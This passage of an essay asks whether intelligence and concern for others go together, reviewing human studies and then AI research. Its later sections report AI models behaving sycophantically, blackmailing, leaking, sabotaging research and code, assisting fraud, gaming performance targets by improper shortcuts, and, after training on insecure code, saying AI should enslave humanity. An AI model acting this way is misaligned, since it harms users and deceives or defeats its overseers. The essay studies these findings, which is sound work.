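Most definitions of "social intelligence" and "emotional intelligence" describe skills, although the names suggest warmth. Mauthe reports that Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence in 1920 as the ability to understand others and act wisely in relation to them. "Wisely" could mean kindly or just shrewdly. David Wechsler later described social intelligence as facility in dealing with human beings. In 1983 Martin Ford and Marie Tisak defined it as the ability to accomplish "relevant objectives in specific social settings", which is a goal-achievement definition limited to social life.

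Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced their theory of emotional intelligence in 1990, defining it as the ability to notice one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use this information to guide thought and action. This definition does not require concern for others, since both good counsellors and swindlers need this ability.

Proposals for a moral intelligence go further. Michele Borba's 2001 book for parents, *Building Moral Intelligence*, lists seven virtues, including empathy, conscience and kindness. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, describe an account in which moral intelligence is based on emotion and also involves caregivers' influence, cognition and moral character. They also mention a four-part model of moral development: sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and character. Sensitivity, such as noticing that a colleague is upset,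 and reasoning, such as working out a fair way to divide a bill, are largely abilities. A moral intelligence that also includes motivation, such as wanting to be fair, depends partly on what a person wants.

Some moral failings, however, are failures of thought. Fair and Fasko retell the story of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag, which held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. The others in his support group sympathised but pointed out that he had not considered her duty to check for contraband and had no reason to think she would take the pictures. Mac could become kinder by correcting these errors, but the same lesson would not help the swindler, who makes neither of them.

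Fair and Fasko also cite a study of children whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never learned social and moral rules, and their behaviour included shoplifting and sexual aggression. This suggests that moral conduct depends on something that intelligence tests don't measure. The study doesn't settle whether to call it an intelligence, and Stanovich would say that doing so only inflates the word.

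### Survival, incentives and luck

Adaptive intelligence is the most developed of these proposals, but it faces several objections. One is that the survival of the species is not the same as concern for others. A dictator who kept everyone in well-guarded breeding camps might make human extinction less likely, while a nurse who comforts the dying does almost nothing to prevent it. Sternberg's 2019 argument covers the survival of one's own genes as well as that of the species, so under it even a warlord who kills his neighbours and has fifty children might count as intelligent. The later definition, in terms of the common good, avoids these results. But it relies much less on the idea of adaptation, so Sternberg needs a moral argument as well as a biological one.

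Collective failures may also come from bad incentives rather than anyone's lack of intelligence. Suppose 100 households live around a lake. Each can save $100 a year by dumping its waste in the water, which does $300 of damage, or $3 to each household. Dumping is each household's best option, because it leaves the household $97 better off whatever the others do. But if they all dump, each saves $100 and suffers $300 of damage, so each is $200 worse off than if nobody had dumped.

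Sternberg would answer that intelligent people change the rules. On the Cambridge Blog, he complains that academic intelligence reflects how well people succeed within a system, not whether they question it. By his standard, a resident who persuades the others to accept an enforced ban on dumping would show more intelligence than one who finds a cheaper way to dump.

That is a good answer, but it doesn't require concern for others, because an entirely selfish household would support the ban to gain $200. Concern becomes essential when the people who suffer can't take part in the agreement. If the waste did no harm for eighty years and then poisoned the lake, today's households could be clever, cooperative and selfish and still leave the problem to their grandchildren.

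Luck is a problem for adaptive intelligence, as it was for Yudkowsky's optimisation power. Sternberg asks in his abstract whether behaviour "actually contributed" to the survival of humans and other species, which sounds like a test of results. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, for example, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to good judgement.

Elsewhere in the article, Sternberg is more forgiving. He notes that people used to believe that fat, rather than sugar, was the main cause of obesity, and says that accepting the best evidence available at the time may have been adaptively intelligent. This is sensible, but it changes the standard from actual outcomes to what a reasonable person could have foreseen. He has also written that people whose carelessness led to their deaths from COVID-19 might have been quite adaptively intelligent in other settings.

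### Who decides what the common good is?

Suppose a government plans a dam that would supply a poor city with electricity and drown a valley where 3,000 people live. Supporters and opponents can both sincerely appeal to the common good. If supporting the right side is part of intelligence, whoever writes an intelligence test also has to decide which side is right.

Sternberg writes in the education magazine Kappan that a good answer on a test of adaptive intelligence promotes a common good over the long and short term, balances the interests involved, and draws on "positive ethical values", but that answers are not generally right or wrong. An examiner could give credit for considering the valley's residents, the city's hospitals and the next fifty years, whichever side the student took. This makes the test fairer, but also closer to a test of thoroughness, on which a well-read cynic could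 do well. Someone would also have to decide which ethical values are positive.

His other reply is that ordinary intelligence tests depend on values too. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, he asks why preventing the destruction of the species should be a matter of values when deciding to test people on number series is not. He is right that somebody chose number series. But people with opposite politics can still agree on the answers, as they can on tests of office work, while they would disagree about how to score a plan to build the dam.

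The objection has less force in extreme cases. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, so we don't need a complete theory of the common good to criticise those who risk it. But even this agreement has limits. Pearce admits that what matters is "hugely contentious", and he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want human beings to continue in their present form. He suggests it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Many people would regard that as the end of humanity rather than an act of kindness.

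### An engineer and a river

An engineer at a dye factory invents a process that cuts production costs by a third. It also releases a toxic by-product into a river that supplies drinking water to a town downstream. No law covers this by-product yet, and the factory makes a lot of money.

We need to know what the engineer wanted before we can apply a goal-achievement definition. Under the common-good version of adaptive intelligence, whether she is intelligent depends on what her work does to everyone it affects. The table shows the result of applying each definition to four versions of her.

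| The engineer | Goal-achievement definition | Adaptive intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Wants profit, knows about the harm and doesn't care | Full credit | Counts against her |
| Wants profit and safe water, but never tests the waste | Counts against her | Counts against her |
| Wants profit and safe water, and finds a clean process that earns a little less | Full credit | Full credit |
| Wants only profit, but filters the waste because she expects a lawsuit | Full credit | Depends on whether motives count |

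The two definitions clearly give different results only for the engineer who knows that the by-product is toxic and doesn't care. If nobody could have known that it was toxic, its toxicity should not count against her intelligence under either definition.

Sternberg's definition leaves open whether adaptive intelligence requires good motives or only good results. An engineer who keeps a town's water safe only because she fears a lawsuit serves the common good without caring about the town. If results are enough, adaptive intelligence requires people to do good but not to care about others. If motives count too, an examiner has to find out what she wants, which is much harder than testing the water.

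Sternberg's earlier standard, the survival of the species, fits the case badly because one poisoned river will not end humanity, though many similar decisions might. He does discuss a manager whose well-paid job involves polluting the ocean, and objects that the usual criteria would count him as intelligent. He makes an exception for people who work for polluting companies because they have no other choice.

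Pearce would say that the engineer who doesn't care may know how many people will fall ill, but doesn't know what it will be like for them. Doctor and colleagues would say that her concern doesn't extend to the town. By their measure, though, she would still have a wide range of concern if she planned to sell the dye on five continents for the next fifty years.

The distinction between not knowing and not caring matters to anyone who wants to protect the river. A course in toxicology would help the engineer who never tested the waste. It would not help the one who already knew, but a heavy fine might change her behaviour. Both lack adaptive intelligence, so the town could not choose a remedy on that basis alone.

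## Do intelligence and concern for others go together in fact?

The engineer who knows her factory is poisoning a river and doesn't care is invented. If very clever people were almost never like her, it would matter less whether a definition of intelligence considered her indifference, because rival definitions would nearly always agree about real people.

Psychologists group mental abilities under one name partly because scores on different tests correlate. If people with high scores were also reliably kinder, there would be a similar case for including kindness under that name, while a weak link would favour separate names. The general factor accounts for 30 to 70 percent of the differences between people's scores on any one test, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.84 between the test and the factor. Concern for others would need a correlation with the factor in that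 range to look like one more mental ability.

Even a correlation that strong wouldn't require anyone to call both qualities by one name. Stanovich's long test of rationality correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.7, and he still treats them as different qualities. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, but they are clearly different things. Researchers also have to measure two qualities separately to find out how closely they are related. If kindness already counted towards a person's intelligence score, the two would correlate automatically.

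### Are callous people cleverer?

Psychologists call three unpleasant personality traits the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate people, narcissism is a sense of superiority, and psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with impulsive, often criminal behaviour. One guess is that clever people are more exploitative because they can get away with it. The opposite guess is that less able people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in other ways.

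O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, found support for neither guess. They pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States and Canada. The average correlations between mental ability and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. They left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so the most extreme cases were largely missing.

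Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies and included offenders. Intelligence correlated −0.08 with psychopathy, in samples totalling 34,253 people, and 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, in much smaller samples. Most of the psychopathy studies used a checklist filled in by a trained assessor, so the result doesn't depend much on callous people describing themselves honestly. The small negative correlation came mainly from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. The tendency to manipulate people with superficial charm was unrelated to intelligence.

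Michels got a different result when he combined the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in all. The correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32, though most of the studies had shown about −0.1 separately. He suggests that each sample may have contained too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. Combining samples can also exaggerate a relationship, for example if one group has both lower test scores and more psychopathy for unrelated reasons. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, surveyed 701 people and also found that intelligence correlated negatively with narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24), but hardly at all with Machiavellianism. Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.32, would account for only a tenth of the variation between people.

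The swindler who reads a lonely widower's feelings well may be less typical than he seems. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, another meta-analysis, covers cognitive empathy, which means understanding what others feel without necessarily sharing it. Cognitive empathy is a large part of what psychologists call emotional intelligence. It correlated at −0.23 with psychopathy, −0.09 with Machiavellianism and 0.06 with narcissism. On average, then, manipulative people are slightly worse than others at understanding feelings. They may lack the ability, or they may not bother to use it on people they don't care about. The correlations are small enough that many swindlers could still be perceptive.

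### Do people with higher test scores give more?

A person can have none of the three dark traits and still do nothing for others, so it helps to look at generosity directly. The largest study comes from Sweden, where military enlistment was compulsory for men and included an intelligence test at 18 or 19. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) matched the scores of about 1.27 million men with official records from decades later. The records showed whether each man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, and whether his household had owned a car that ran on electricity or another cleaner fuel. For the younger men, they also showed who had voted in the 2009 European election.

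Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to have given to charity as men with the lowest. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was among men who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points. It also gives the result for 5,890 pairs of male twins, in which Elinder and Erixson compared each man with his brother.

| Behaviour | Increase per standard deviation | Increase between twins | Approximate correlation |
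|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% | 0.19 |
| Voted | 30% | 11% | 0.26 |
| Had a cleaner car | 14% | 13% | 0.05 |

The correlations in the last column can be calculated from the other published figures, and look less impressive than the percentages. Only about 17 percent of the men gave, so a 41 percent increase means about seven more givers per hundred men.

A single record of giving is a crude measure of how much a man cares about others, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.19. If the reliability of the intelligence test were 0.9 and that of the giving record only 0.4, the correction Spearman demonstrated with the shooting target would raise the correlation to about 0.32. That would be a real relationship, but well below the range of correlations between mental abilities.

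The twin comparison removes much of the influence of family, school and neighbourhood, and intelligence is still linked with giving. The version in the *Economic Journal*, by Elinder and Erixson (2025), reports that most of the link also remains after controlling for factors through which intelligence might affect giving. In the working paper, income, education and family situation explained only a small part of the link. Uppsala University's announcement, *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), describes the impact of intelligence as "direct and profound". This overstates the evidence, because twins can differ in many ways besides intelligence, particularly if they aren't identical. A brother who scored higher may also have had better health or different friends.

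These behaviours are also uncertain evidence of concern for others. A man may vote for lower taxes for himself, or buy an electric car because it is cheap to run. Giving to charity is better evidence, and Elinder and Erixson found no sign that men adjusted their gifts to qualify for a tax reduction. But the records include only donors who gave the charity their personal identity number, so they leave out anonymous gifts. They also leave out unpaid help, such as driving a neighbour to hospital every Sunday to see her husband.

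Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 men, whose self-reported altruism rose by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation in test score. But when Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) surveyed 662 people, IQ was almost unrelated to how much they said they had given to charity in the past year (a correlation of 0.01) or how many hours they said they had recently volunteered (−0.06). Elinder and Erixson also cite laboratory experiments in which people divide money with strangers. People with higher scores gave more in some of these experiments and less in others, and some experiments found no difference.

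### Does cooperation show that people care?

Some of the strongest effects of intelligence on social behaviour appear in experiments where groups play the same game repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) divided students into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test, without telling them how they had been grouped. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players secretly choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12.

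After each round, the same pair had a three-in-four chance of playing another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Both groups started with similar rates of cooperation. During the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the higher-scoring students but stayed at about 40 percent among the lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost their partner's trust.

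Even a selfish player has good reason to cooperate, so the higher-scoring students were not necessarily nicer. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for the rest of the game. You can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points if you always cooperate and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 if you always defect, a difference of 67. If your partner always defects, you lose only 13 points by trying cooperation once. A player who cares only about points should therefore try it if there is a one-in-six chance of meeting a cooperative partner.

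Proto and colleagues also ran the game with only a one-in-two chance of another round, so games lasted two rounds on average. By the same calculation, the benefit of cooperating with a cooperative partner falls from 67 points to 21, while the loss from trusting a defector is still 13. Cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of higher-scoring students. Cooperating in any given round still helped the other player as much as before, so students who cooperated out of concern for their partners should have carried on. The students' explanations fit this reading, since the two groups gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

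The higher-scoring students were like a shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheated customers don't come back. It takes some intelligence to see that honesty is good for business, and his customers benefit from it, but his honesty doesn't show that he cares about them. To find out whether he does, we would have to see whether he gives correct change to a confused tourist who won't be back.

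A follow-up experiment supports the same point. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Players then cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In some versions of another game, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

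A game that people play only once gives better evidence of fairness, because being generous can't earn anything later. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Stephen Burks and others in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. People with higher IQs sent more. As the second player, they returned more than others did to a partner who had sent a lot, and less to a partner who had sent little. Paying back a stranger you will never deal with again goes beyond self-interest, but this kindness is still fairly conditional.

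### Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Researchers can also compare AI systems of different ability, and can test what a system knows about ethics separately from what it does. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* with 26 chat models, all now well out of date. They scored each model's general ability using twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared that score with the model's results on tests of ethics.

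Models' ability correlated at 0.82 with their scores on a test of recognising ordinary moral considerations. That is as strong as the correlations between many tests of ability, and it isn't surprising, since a model needs to understand a situation to judge it. But more capable models tended to behave worse on two measures of conduct. Ability correlated at −0.50 with behaving well in text adventure games that offer chances to gain by harming others, and at −0.67 with avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

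Incompetence may explain part of this. A very weak model may fail to flatter a user because it hasn't inferred what the user believes. Some newer tests have the same problem, since a model that tries and fails to do something harmful gets the same credit as one that refuses.

A more recent study suggests that ability and conduct have no stable relationship. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured models' knowledge with two standard exams. Among 20 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success in simulated customer service. Among 21, it correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. But when Wang and colleagues added 19 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16, and among the added models alone it was 0.07. Such small sets of models can't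 establish much, and Wang and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory.

How safely a model behaved seemed to depend more on who developed it than on how much it knew. Models from different developers differed in safety even when their exam scores were similar, and among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged close to zero.

Comparisons between large and small models from the same family also give mixed results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests models under pressure to meet a performance target. In one comparison, the larger model was better at finding improper ways to hit the target, and used them. In another, the larger model was better at recognising that a shortcut was unethical, refused to take it, and admitted missing the target. Greater ability can evidently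 lead to either behaviour.

Ability does not guarantee good conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic announced four case studies on its *Alignment Science Blog* in which leading models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Changing a system's conduct by training

Correlations across models leave it unclear what causes what. Experiments on a single model are more informative, because researchers can change its conduct and see whether its abilities have to change too.

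In the simplest case, a model's behavior changes without any training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the model and its abilities were the same. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated such scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction.

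Training can have larger effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

One possible explanation is that the training damages the model's general reasoning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests this. Models that lost more ability tended to behave somewhat worse, but the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.27. The more telling comparison is between two models with similar training, only one of which learned from harmful content. That model's behaviour changed more, which loss of ability alone can't explain.

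These models may also know something about how they have changed. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that they can describe their changed behaviour to some extent, and that their descriptions change again after corrective training. If they do know this, a model can recognise that its conduct is bad and continue anyway, as people can.

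Kutasov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

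Training the model to give people thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with far less material. In these conversations, only the user faced a temptation. The model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. It is unlikely to have simply become more intelligent, since the training was about ethics rather than mathematics or programming.

Teaching reasons worked much better than teaching actions, which shows that explanations are an effective way to pass on values. Someone who agrees with Pearce that cruelty is a kind of ignorance could find this encouraging, but the trainers chose the reasons, and explanations might also work for a trainer with worse values.

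Knowing the reasons is not always enough either. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could memorise Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, without adopting its values. They also found that training on scenarios close to the test can produce a good score but little improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A person who has learned to pass a profession's ethics exam may likewise behave badly in situations the exam did not cover.

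Nobody can retrain people's values in this way and then repeat their IQ tests. The closest human evidence comes from people with accidental brain damage, such as the children who had normal intelligence but never learned moral rules after early damage to the front of the brain.

### What about very different minds?

All the AI systems in these studies learned from text that people wrote, and developers then trained nearly all of them to behave well. Human writing is full of moral argument and villains, so a model trained on it will learn a good deal about both. If the most capable models of the next few years behave better than today's, that wouldn't show that intelligence produces kindness on its own, because the reason may be that the companies with the most computing power can also afford the most safety training.

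The evidence on people has a similar limit. Human beings grow up in families, depend on one another and mostly share the same basic emotions, so a modest link between test scores and generosity may depend on these conditions. That makes the link weak evidence about a mind with a different history.

The training experiments therefore support only part of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They show that developers can make a system behave much better or much worse without a matching change in its abilities. They don't show that someone could build a brilliant system that cares only about paperclips, and they can't rule out that a far more capable mind would reconsider its goals in ways that present systems do not.
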